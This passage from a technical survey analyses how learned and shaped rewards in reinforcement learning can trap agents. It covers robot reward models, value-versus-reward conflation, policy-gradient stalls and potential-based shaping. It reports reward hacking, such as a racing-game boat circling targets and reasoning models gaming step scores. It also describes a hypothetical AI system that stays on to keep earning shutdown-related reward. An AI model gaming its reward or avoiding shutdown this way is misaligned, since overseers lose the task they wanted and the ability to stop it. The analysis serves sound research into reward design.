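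Their example has three states. The expert goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal. The agent goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, to $s_2$ again and then to the goal. Moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$ makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so $D$ is 1/2 for that step. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so $D$ is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so $D$ is 0 for that step. With natural logarithms, the positive formula gives these steps rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The direct route would earn more only if the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ earned less than about 2% of what the final step earns, but it earns 63%.

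Retraining the discriminator hardly helps. However many times the agent loops, half of its steps still go from $s_1$ to $s_2$, so $D$ stays at 1/2 there. The reward for finishing rises only slowly as the agent finishes less often. If the agent passes through $s_1$ an average of $n$ times per episode, the reward for the final step is $\log(n+1)$. Looping forever from $s_2$ is worth about 34.5, and the final step's reward reaches that only when $n$ is around $10^{15}$.

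Kostrikov and colleagues found that a reward that is always positive can help on some tasks and harm on others. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose true reward includes a bonus for every step it survives. They trained it with a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned 0.5 for every step, so the agent received a constant positive reward and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed an agent that directly copied the expert's actions. Some of the success of adversarial imitation on such tasks may therefore come from the sign of the reward. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, and the true reward penalized every step. With the same positive formula and 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely.

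A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can give positive or negative rewards. But early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's unskilled steps from the demonstrated ones, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

Kostrikov and colleagues' correction is to learn a reward for what happens after the end. They make the terminal state, which they call the *absorbing state* $s_a$, an explicit part of both the demonstrations and the agent's own runs. The discriminator then sets a reward for it as for any other state. Since the agent stays there forever, the last step and everything after it are together worth

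$$r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r(s_a)$$

where $r_{\text{last}}$ is the reward for the last step alone.

An expert who finishes quickly spends most of the time in the absorbing state. An agent that keeps circling is rarely there, so $D$ is high in that state and the agent has an incentive to finish. Once the agent matches the expert, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere, both before and after the task ends, and the agent gains nothing by lingering or by leaving early. With this correction, the arm quickly learned to imitate its human demonstrators. The correction is somewhat inconvenient because, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out, it turns a task of finite length into an endless one and requires engineers to add the extra state to every environment.

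### States that a success classifier wrongly accepts

In the simplest use of a success classifier, an engineer trains it once on examples of success and failure and then leaves it fixed. Singh and colleagues explain that the policy can then reach states unlike any in the training data, which the classifier wrongly labels as successes. Because the agent seeks reward, it is likely to find such states. It has little reason to visit states that the classifier wrongly rejects, so the errors it exploits are false positives. To prevent these errors in advance, the engineer would need negative examples from the entire state space.

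Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's negative examples and keeps retraining the classifier. If the agent settles in a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, that state soon makes up much of the negative data and its reward drops. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, includes VICE as a defence against this kind of exploitation.

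The yes-or-no questions in Singh and colleagues' method are another defence. At fixed intervals, their program asks a person about the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question. They also tried the common rule of asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, but it did not work well. A robot doesn't need an accurate classifier everywhere, only one without false positives in the places that the policy seeks out. They compared the options on a real robot arm, with 80 images of success for each task and ten trials of each trained policy:

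| How the classifier learned | Pushing a mug onto a coaster | Draping a cloth over a box | Placing a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, then fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Visited states as negatives | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions to a person | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

False positives may not explain all of the fixed classifier's failures. In a simulated version with a cabinet door, agents with a fixed classifier failed in nearly every run, but so did agents that received the true reward only on success, so some of the difficulty was finding the goal. A classifier that jumps abruptly from failure to success gives the agent no more guidance along the way than that true reward does. Singh and colleagues therefore smoothed their classifiers by training them on blends of images and labels.

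### Side effects of treating visits as failures

If every state the agent visits counts as a failure, then the states in its successful runs do too. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this problem in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". As the agent improves, more of its runs succeed, but the discriminator is still trained to score them low even though they look like the expert's. It can do so only by relying on features of the demonstrations that are irrelevant to the task. The standard method solved none of the four levels they tried. When they used the true reward to remove successful runs from the negative examples, without showing that reward to the agent, learning needed at most a tenth as much experience.

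This filter is only a diagnostic tool, because a designer who had the true reward would not need to learn one. For practical use, Żołna and colleagues pair each run with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. A run that ended at the yellow key almost certainly failed to reach a red ball, so labelling it a failure is nearly always right. This reduces false negatives, but the discriminator never sees the agent's runs with their real instructions, and the agent may exploit its errors on them. They had to train an additional discriminator to guard against the resulting false positives.

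Training a success classifier with visited states as negatives also affects the reward on the way to the goal. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) mapped the rewards from such classifiers in a maze that the agent has to cross from top left to bottom right. A classifier trained to convergence drew a sharp boundary between the successes and everything else, which gave the agent almost no signal. Standard ways of softening the boundary, such as stopping training early, produced misleading peaks in the reward. In the paper's experiments, VICE learned to favour closeness to the goal in $x$ and $y$ coordinates, and the agent got stuck because a position in a maze can be close in coordinates but still a long walk from the goal. Continual retraining on visited states did not get it out.

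Their own method fits the classifier to each state twice, once with the state labelled a success and once with it labelled a failure, and compares how well the two labels fit. If the classifier has a separate parameter for each state, they prove that the resulting probability of success is

$$\frac{G(s) + 1}{N(s) + G(s) + 2}$$

where $G(s)$ counts the examples of success in that state and $N(s)$ counts the agent's visits. A state that nobody has visited gets 1/2, and after 98 visits it gets 1/100. A place where the agent lingers therefore loses its reward. A neural network also generalises between states, which steered the agent towards the goal, and by the end of training it had covered only about 70% of the maze. The method rewards unvisited states on purpose, as an incentive to explore, which makes the learned reward unsafe to freeze. The parts of the maze that the agent never entered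 may still have a high reward.

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, drew a similar map for a reward learned from videos. Their network compares two frames of the same expert video with the Bradley-Terry model and learns to score the later frame higher. The score rises along the expert's route, so, as they acknowledge, it resembles a value function more than a reward. They trained it on 20 demonstrations in a maze with two walls. The map shows spuriously high scores in regions that the expert never entered, where the network had no frames to learn from and could only extrapolate. An agent that always moves towards a higher score may therefore not reach the goal.

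To correct them, Yang and colleagues add a discriminator:

$$\hat R(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha\big[\log D(s) - \log(1 - D(s))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the ranking score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $D$ is the probability that the state came from the expert, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the correction. At first the discriminator was also wrong, favouring the whole right half of the maze. During training, it learned to give lower scores to states off the expert's route, and the spurious peaks disappeared from the combined map. The correction comes from the agent's own visits, so the agent has to go to some of the wrong places before the reward improves. A real robot arm trained with the combined reward learned to push an object past an obstacle, open a drawer and draw, all of which it failed to learn with a discriminator alone. That comparison is evidence that the ranking score helps, but it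 doesn't show how much harm the score would have done without the discriminator.

### Reward models for many tasks

Newer reward models for robots use one network for many tasks. The network takes a video and an instruction and returns a score. The training data are still mostly successful demonstrations, often with elapsed time as the label for progress. In a successful run, progress increases with time, so the data don't show which of the two the model should reward. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. On most runs that stalled, went backwards or ended unfinished, the scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators tracked elapsed time more closely than the actual state of the task.

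They also measured false credit on failures that resemble successes, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper or putting an object in the wrong place. A failed run gets false credit if its final score reaches the median for completed runs of the same task. VLAC-Cut, TOPReward and VLAC-8B gave false credit to at least half of these failures, while Robometer and Flora-Rewarder gave it to few. Scores during a run were less reliable than final scores. When a robot put something in the wrong place, none of the specialised reward models lowered its score more than half the time.

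Results for the same model can differ a lot between tests. *TOPReward* (2026) reports that a random success outscored a random failure 94% of the time in 279 robot attempts, but Liang and colleagues found that the model picked out the most complete run less often than chance. The earlier test combined scores from several prompts and used different robots and failures, and either difference could explain the gap. *Robometer* (2026) found that VLAC rejected many successful runs and that GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, accepted many failed ones. VLAC could reject many successes and still have a high rate of false credit in the later test, because when a model gives completed runs low scores, their median is also low and a failed run can easily reach it.

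Even a reward model that does well on such tests can teach a robot the wrong behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026) describes training a robot policy on rewards from Robometer. Task success rose, but so did wrong-object failures, such as opening a different drawer from the one in the instruction. Training on the simulator's own task-completion signal raised success but not wrong-object failures. The reward model still separated successes from failures and did not rank wrong-object failures above successes.

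The explanation lies in how the training reweights behaviour. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for departing from the original policy $\pi_0$, the best policy produces each run $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, \exp\big(\hat R(\tau)/\beta\big)$$

A type of failure that scores below success still becomes more common if it scores above the runs it replaces. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer in 20% of runs, the wrong one in 10% and neither in 70%, and a reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Training with $\beta = 0.5$ changes the shares to about 50%, 14% and 36%. The success rate more than doubles, but the robot also opens the wrong drawer more often than before training, even though the reward model ranked every outcome correctly.

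## When does a rewarded non-goal state trap the agent?

A learned reward function can reward a non-goal state without stopping the agent from reaching the goal. The agent stays in that state only if collecting its reward indefinitely is worth more than all the reward it would collect by moving on. Both amounts are easy to calculate in the corridor.

### The threshold in the corridor

The learned reward gives 0.05 for each step in cell 4 and 1 at the goal. An agent that walks to cell 4 and stays there arrives at step 4 and earns

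$$0.05\,(\gamma^4 + \gamma^5 + \dots) = 0.05 \cdot \frac{\gamma^4}{1-\gamma} = 4.80$$

An agent that walks straight to the goal passes through cell 4 once and arrives at step 6, so its learned return is $0.05\gamma^4 + \gamma^6 = 0.99$. A training algorithm that maximises the learned return perfectly will therefore produce an agent that never reaches the goal, even though the true return is 0 for staying in cell 4 and 0.94 for reaching the goal.

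To find the smallest error that does this, let $x$ be the reward per step in cell 4 and compare the two options from that cell. Staying forever is worth $x/(1-\gamma)$. Moving on is worth $x + \gamma^2$, one last payment in cell 4 and then the goal two steps later. Staying wins when

$$\frac{x}{1-\gamma} > x + \gamma^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x > \gamma(1-\gamma) = 0.0099$$

So any reward above 0.0099 per step traps an optimal agent, although the goal pays about a hundred times as much.

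The threshold depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0.09, so the error of 0.05 does no harm. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it is about 0.001, which the same error exceeds. Engineers raise the discount factor so that an agent will work towards distant rewards, but this also gives more weight to small rewards that never stop.

The threshold depends even more on how long the agent can collect reward at the goal. Suppose the episode continued after the agent reached cell 6, and the goal gave a reward of 1 per step forever. Moving on would then be worth $x + \gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, and the threshold would rise to $\gamma = 0.99$. If the goal gives this reward for only $k$ steps, the threshold is $\gamma(1-\gamma^k)$.

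| What happens at the goal | Reward per step in cell 4 that traps the agent | Does 0.05 trap it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 once, then the episode ends | above 0.0099 | yes |
| Pays 1 per step for five steps | above 0.049 | yes |
| Pays 1 per step for six steps | above 0.058 | no |
| Pays 1, then the agent returns to cell 0 and keeps collecting | above 0.169 | no |
| Pays 1 per step forever | above 0.99 | no |

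The learned reward for cell 4 is equally wrong in every row. Whether it traps the agent depends on how often the agent can collect the goal's reward compared with cell 4's. In the fourth row, the agent's return continues across restarts. Most training restarts the agent after each episode, but the return being maximised normally stops when the episode ends, so the first row applies.

A reward model that had learned the whole value function, as the standard method can from human preferences, would give a reward of 0.99 per step in cell 5 and 1 at the goal. Staying in cell 5 would then have a return of 99, compared with 1.98 for moving to the goal. But preferences determine the value function only up to an additive constant. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, cell 5 gives −0.01 per step and the goal gives 0, so the agent goes straight to the goal. In a task that ends, whether learning value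 as reward traps the agent therefore depends on a constant that the preferences do not determine.

### A task that never ends

The example that Marklund and colleagues analyse avoids this ambiguity, because adding a constant to every step's reward does not change how policies rank in a task that goes on forever. It has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, moving succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the agent remains there. Moving from the middle state always leads to the goal, and the agent always returns from the goal to the common state. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 in the middle state and a large number $M$ at the goal. The agent can stay in the common state or the middle state indefinitely, but not at the goal. A policy's score is its long-run average reward per step.

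With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle and one at the goal, then starts again. Each round of 102 steps earns 19, or 0.186 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve.

Now let the learned reward be correct except in the middle state, where it gives 1 instead of −1. Always moving earns 21 per round under the learned reward, or 0.206 per step. Moving to the middle state and staying there earns 1 per step. The agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the lowest that any policy can get. The exact threshold follows from the same comparison. If $x$ is the learned reward of the middle state, staying wins when

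$$x > \frac{\epsilon(x + M)}{1+2\epsilon} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x > \frac{\epsilon M}{1+\epsilon} = 0.198$$

Marklund and colleagues are mainly interested in errors that come from confusing reward with value. They say that a learned reward *conflates* the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,R(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

$V_*$ is the best policy's value function, adapted to an endless task by counting only how far future rewards exceed their long-run average. At $\beta = 0$ the learned reward is correct, and at $\beta = 1$ it is pure value. They prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the learned reward has a true average reward of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

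By their formulas, even a slight conflation of reward with value can trap the agent. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$, the values relative to the common state are 18.6 for the middle state and 19.8 for the goal, although the true rewards are −1 and 20. The two values are close because the middle state is one step from the goal. Mixing about 6.1% of value into the reward is enough to make staying in the middle state the best policy. If the goal's reward is 1,000 instead of 20, about 1.1% is enough. The threshold falls because a larger goal reward also raises the middle state's value, and the agent can collect the resulting error at every step.

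A second theorem covers the extreme case, where the reward model learns pure value from preferences between single transitions. The trap then appears whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$, which is 1.01 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. The agent loses 1 in the middle state on each trip, so the goal is worth reaching only if $M$ is above 1. The trap therefore appears in practically every version of the task that is worth doing.

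### Why the failure is sudden

The behaviour changes abruptly as the error grows. At a learned reward of 0.197 in the middle state, the best policy is exactly the right one, but at 0.199 it is the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues explain the jump with an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents spending all the time in one of the three states, and every other point represents some division of time among them. Policies cannot achieve most of these divisions. When $\epsilon = 0.01$, no policy can spend more than about 1% of its time at the goal, so the achievable divisions form a thin sliver along the edge opposite the goal's corner.

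The sliver is a triangle. At one corner the agent stays in the common state, at another it stays in the middle state, and at the third it always moves. The average reward is highest at the point of the sliver farthest in the direction that the rewards point, which is always a corner unless two corners tie. The true reward points almost straight at the goal, and the best corner is the one where the agent always moves. But the long edge from there to the middle state's corner is almost perpendicular to that direction, so a slight tilt of the reward is enough to make the middle state's corner the best one. Under the best policy, the agent then spends all of its time in the middle state instead of 1%.

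The corridor example has the same structure. The goal's occupancy can never exceed 0.94 because reaching the goal ends the episode, while cell 4's occupancy can reach 96.

### Which environments are vulnerable

From the example, Marklund and colleagues derive two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflation. The first is that some states have high reward but the agent cannot visit them often. The second is that the agent can often visit other states that have high value but rewards well below average. In the corridor and the three-state task, the rewarded state is also one or two steps from the goal, where people judging progress would give the most credit.

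The theorem covers only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Besides the Atari agent that stays at the top of a ladder, they offer two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for gradually longer periods. A reward learned from professionals' transcripts would probably credit short periods of resistance. Since a cured patient leaves, the therapist could earn more reward by repeating short exercises forever. In the second, the designer wants an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward credits steps towards shutting down. The system can keep earning that credit only while it stays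 on. Both cases meet the conditions in theory, but whether a real reward model would contain the error has to be tested.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports a trap of this kind. An agent had 100 steps to water all the tomatoes in a small grid by walking onto their cells. The true reward function gave reward only for the first visit to each tomato. The standard method was trained on 1,800 preferences, many of which favored the run that visited more tomato cells, and it learned to reward every step in such a cell. The resulting policy went to one tomato and stayed there. The paper describes this as confusing means with ends, but human expectations can't have caused the error, because the preference labels were simulated from the true reward over complete runs. The first condition seems to matter whatever the source of the error. Here, the learned reward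 was available at every step, but the true reward was available only once per tomato.

### When the learned function is an advantage

Knox and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about people who look ahead, in their work on mistaking advantage for reward. They assume that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the return lost by not acting optimally in it:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

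The star marks the values of an optimal policy. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step, for example, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The clip towards the goal has a regret of 0, while the clip away from it has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The probability of preferring one clip to another is the logistic function of the difference between their summed advantages.

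This has the same form as the standard preference model, with $A^*$ in place of the reward. An engineer who fits the standard model to such preferences will therefore learn an estimate of the optimal advantage and treat it as a reward. If the estimate is exact, this does no harm. Optimal actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage, so the highest possible total from any state is 0, and an agent gets it only by always taking optimal actions. In the corridor, waiting in cell 4 has an advantage of −0.0098. Waiting there forever adds up to −0.98, while walking to the goal adds up to 0.

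Value is a dangerous reward and advantage a safe one, though both come from people who anticipate the future, partly because the two learned functions can depend on different things. The reward model in Marklund and colleagues' theorem assigns one number to each state, so it rewards the agent every time it is in a promising state. The function in Knox and colleagues' analysis assigns a number to each action in each state, so it can give zero to stepping forward from cell 4 and a penalty to waiting there. The clips' starting states also matter. In a deterministic task without discounting, the two accounts predict the same choices between clips that start in the same state, because the value of that state cancels. Their predictions can differ when the starting states differ, because under regret, starting close to the goal does not raise a clip's score.

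A function learned from limited data only approximates the advantage, so it can still trap the agent. Training on clips of equal length leaves an added constant undetermined, so the learned value of the best action in a state can easily be above or below zero. Knox and colleagues consider loops, sequences of steps that start and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total under the learned function, an agent that treats the function as reward can repeat that loop forever and collect unlimited reward, so it will never end the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the episode, even in a task where it would do better to continue. This reasoning assumes no discounting. With the corridor's discount factor of 0.99, never finishing becomes the best policy once the constant exceeds 0.0101 per step.

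Knox and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing two ways of using the same learned function. A *greedy* agent takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, so an added constant cannot affect it. The other agent treats the function as reward and maximises its sum. The two should differ only where the loops push the second agent towards ending or continuing, and the direction of that push should predict which agent does better. The tests used 90 grid tasks of at most ten cells, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated preferences, clips of one or two steps, and labels with and without noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of these fitted the prediction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

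The result strongly supports the loop explanation, but 75 in 1,080 is not an estimate of how often real agents fall into such traps. The tasks were tiny, the simulated people followed the regret model, and equal performance does not mean both agents did well. Nobody has yet worked out what makes the best loop's total positive or negative, so an engineer cannot tell in advance whether a learned reward function will trap the agent in a loop.

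Knox and colleagues address the undetermined constant by using clips that continue past the end of the episode, which tie the rest of the function to the zero that applies there. In 30 larger random grids, these clips moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero at every size of data set, but not all the way. According to the paper's text, agents that treated the function as reward performed poorly without such clips, while greedy agents were not noticeably affected. Some of the figure captions instead attribute the significant improvement to the greedy agents, but the theory supports the text. Subtracting the highest learned advantage in each state would remove the problem completely, and when Knox and colleagues tried this in 90 small grids, the two agents performed identically. The researchers advise against it because it could change the best policy if people judge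 clips by the sum of rewards.

The case for harmlessness also depends on which policy people compare the agent with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites two 2026 papers, by Park and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which argue that regret relative to the agent's current policy may represent human judgement better than regret relative to an optimal one. The proof would not carry over directly to that kind of regret, because some actions have positive advantages under a mediocre policy, and a loop of such actions could have a positive total even if the estimate had no error.

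Knox and colleagues point out that the usual fine-tuning of chatbots from human preferences avoids this problem because it treats each reply as a separate task. This amounts to a discount factor of zero, so rewards from different replies never add up. A similar problem can arise when a reward model scores every step of a model's reasoning. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that summing these scores made the model favour thinking steps over attempts to solve the problem. When an unsuitable baseline penalised answers with more steps, the model learned to put everything into one very long step. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), two kinds of step-level reward rose quickly while the outputs became repetitive and accuracy declined. A language model never returns to exactly the same state, since its text keeps growing, but repeating a highly rewarded kind of step works much like going round a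 loop.

### When learning merely stalls

In all of these traps, staying is the best policy under the learned reward, and a better training algorithm would find it sooner. An agent can also stay in the wrong state because training has not yet found a better policy, even if the reward is correct. The visits may look identical in both cases, with nearly all the time spent in cell 4.

Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step in the direction that raises its return, show how this happens. In a common version, each action in each state has a score $\theta_{s,a}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the slope for each score, which in terms of the occupancy measure is

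$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a)$$

The update is large only if the agent often visits the state, often takes the action there and gains from taking it. If an agent in cell 4 steps right once in a thousand times, the update that would make this step more common is multiplied by 0.001. The agent also rarely visits cell 5, so the policy there hardly improves either.

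In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) show how long this can last in a task with one state and three actions, which give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy initially chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The first update raises the second action's score over four times as fast as the best action's, mostly because the policy tries the second action five times as often. The policy therefore shifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it, even though every update uses the exact gradient. Near that point, the policy still sometimes tries the worst action, which lowers the average reward and makes the second-best action look better than average. The best action gains on the second-best only if the policy tries the best action at least four times as often as the worst.

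The reward in this example is correct, and softmax policy gradient does eventually reach the best policy, but it can take a very long time. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task where progress is exponentially slow, even though the best policy takes the same action in every state that matters. A different algorithm can speed this up without changing the reward. Mei and Osband weight each part of the update by the action's advantage and by how unlikely the action was. This suppresses the influence of rare bad actions, and their method escapes much faster. Their guarantee does not cover neural networks that share parameters between states, but in an image-classification test with such a network, the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the standard one.

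Reward errors can also stall an agent without changing the best policy. If cell 4 gives a reward of 0.005 per step, below the threshold of 0.0099, staying there forever is worth 0.5 and moving on is worth 0.985. The best policy is still to finish, so the reward is not misspecified by the definition used so far. But an agent that has never reached the goal has found reward only in cell 4, so it may stay there. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves a related result for policy gradient when a model receives one reward for a complete output. The policy can shift probability toward outputs with mediocre learned reward and stay near them for an arbitrarily long time. This slows the rise in true reward, even when the learned reward is too low to cause reward hacking. Errors that give such outputs too little reward can therefore speed up learning.

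More training or exploration can free a stalled agent, but it only makes an agent in an optimal trap more certain to stay. In an optimal trap, staying earns more learned return than finishing, so comparing the agent's learned return with that of one successful run by a person or another agent can help tell the two cases apart. Marklund and colleagues note that the learned reward in a video of the Atari agent is high as it climbs the ladder, but this doesn't show that staying there earns more learned return than fetching the key.

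## Which of these failures does reward shaping prevent?

An agent that gets no reward until it finishes a task may never discover that finishing earns one. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. This can help a stalled agent make progress, but if the agent can collect the added rewards repeatedly without finishing the task, it may learn to do that instead.

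The shortage of reward is a real problem. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random takes only 63 steps on average to get from cell 0 to the goal. But if every wait and every step to the left sent it back to cell 0, it would need six steps to the right in a row, which would take 1,092 steps on average. Doubling the distance would then raise the average to almost 800,000. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners often deal with this by shaping the reward instead of using special exploration algorithms. Even the best general-purpose exploration may have to visit every state at least once, whereas a hint about where the goal lies lets the agent skip whole regions. In their example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze, and a good hint lets it skip half the maze.

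### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and losing none on the rest. Marklund and colleagues write that the bicycle circled its goal, as do Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) in *ELLA*. In the original passage, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it circled its starting point, so the agent could earn reward without getting close to the goal.

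Klassen's lecture reduces the problem to four positions in a line, with the goal after the last. Each step between positions gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step forward between positions raises the reward for that step to 2, while a step back still gives -1. Going forward and back therefore gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that keeps doing this will eventually collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

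The boat comes from CoastRunners, a racing game in which players score by hitting targets laid out along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to maximise this score, which the researchers had assumed would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored more than is possible by finishing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

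Both agents collect a repeatable reward, but the remedy depends on where that reward came from. Randløv and Alstrøm added their bonus to a task that already had a goal, whereas the boat's only reward was the game's own score, which came from the targets.

### Rewards that cancel

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential-based shaping is a safe way to add rewards. With $\Phi(s)$ for the potential of state $s$, the extra reward for a transition from $s$ to $s'$ is

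$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem is that every policy that is optimal with $F$ added is also optimal without it, and vice versa. To see why, add up the extra reward over a run that starts in $s_0$ and never ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Phi(s_t) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it moves on. The discount is the same both times, so the two cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, as long as the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Nothing the agent does can change that amount, so for every policy

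$$J_{R+F}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The theorem covers only optimal policies, but this equation implies that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies. The same sum applies from any later state, so shaping lowers $V^\pi(s)$ and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ by the same $\Phi(s)$ and leaves the advantage of every action unchanged.

In Klassen's line of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 for each step forward, but they also subtract 3 for each step back. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as with no bonus. Without discounting, potential-based rewards around any loop add up to zero. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the people training virtual dogs gave a positive total for the loop through the flowerbed, so their feedback was not potential-based.

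*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) states the theorem's converse: if $F$ does not have this form, there are some transition probabilities and some true reward for which no policy that is optimal with $F$ is optimal without it. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If no set of potentials produces the bonuses, then the bonuses around some loop add up to something other than zero, say +1. If the true reward for each trip around that loop is −0.5, the agent should avoid the loop, but with the bonuses it gains 0.5 per trip and circles forever.

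A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless. With a reward of 0.005 per step in cell 4, for example, the corridor's best policy is still to finish. The converse implies only that nobody can guarantee that such a bonus is safe without knowing something about the environment and the true reward.

### The corridor's bonus as a potential

Suppose the 0.05 in cell 4 is a potential and every other cell has a potential of 0. The agent now gains $0.99 \times 0.05 = 0.0495$ for stepping into cell 4, loses 0.0005 for each step it waits there, and loses 0.05 when it steps out. If it arrives at step 4, waits for ten steps and then leaves, the extra rewards cancel:

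| What the agent does | Extra reward each time | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Steps into cell 4 | +0.0495 | +0.0480 |
| Waits for ten steps | −0.0005 | −0.0046 |
| Steps out | −0.05 | −0.0434 |
| All together | | 0 |

If the agent never leaves the trap, the small penalties for waiting add up to −0.0480 and cancel the reward for entering. The agent's choice then depends on the true reward, which is 0 for staying and 0.94 for reaching the goal. A larger potential does not make the trap more attractive, because the penalties grow in proportion.

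Leaving the discount factor out of the formula is an easy mistake, and it breaks the guarantee. If the extra reward were $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the agent could wait without penalty but would still lose the whole potential when it left. In the corridor, a potential above 0.98 in cell 4 would then trap the agent, because the penalty for leaving would exceed the goal's value from that cell.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

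The cancellation in the proof depends on a run that never ends. If a run stops after $N$ steps, the agent arrives in the last state and never moves on, so it never pays back that state's potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the sum for this case:

$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions affect which state it ends in, so the middle term can change which policy is best. Grześ gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$. Shaping therefore makes the exit with no reward the better choice whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

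The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the run ends. Paying no shaping reward on the last step, as was suggested earlier, isn't enough, because the same difference in potential could occur one step earlier. The rule also applies when a time limit stops the run. Suppose cell 4 has a potential of 2, all other cells have 0, and the program stops every run after 20 steps. Without the rule, an agent that waits in cell 4 until the end keeps $2\gamma^{20} = 1.64$, more than the 0.94 for reaching the goal. The rule reduces the reward for waiting to zero. The potential of cell 4 drops to zero only if the run stops there, so the cell can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through.

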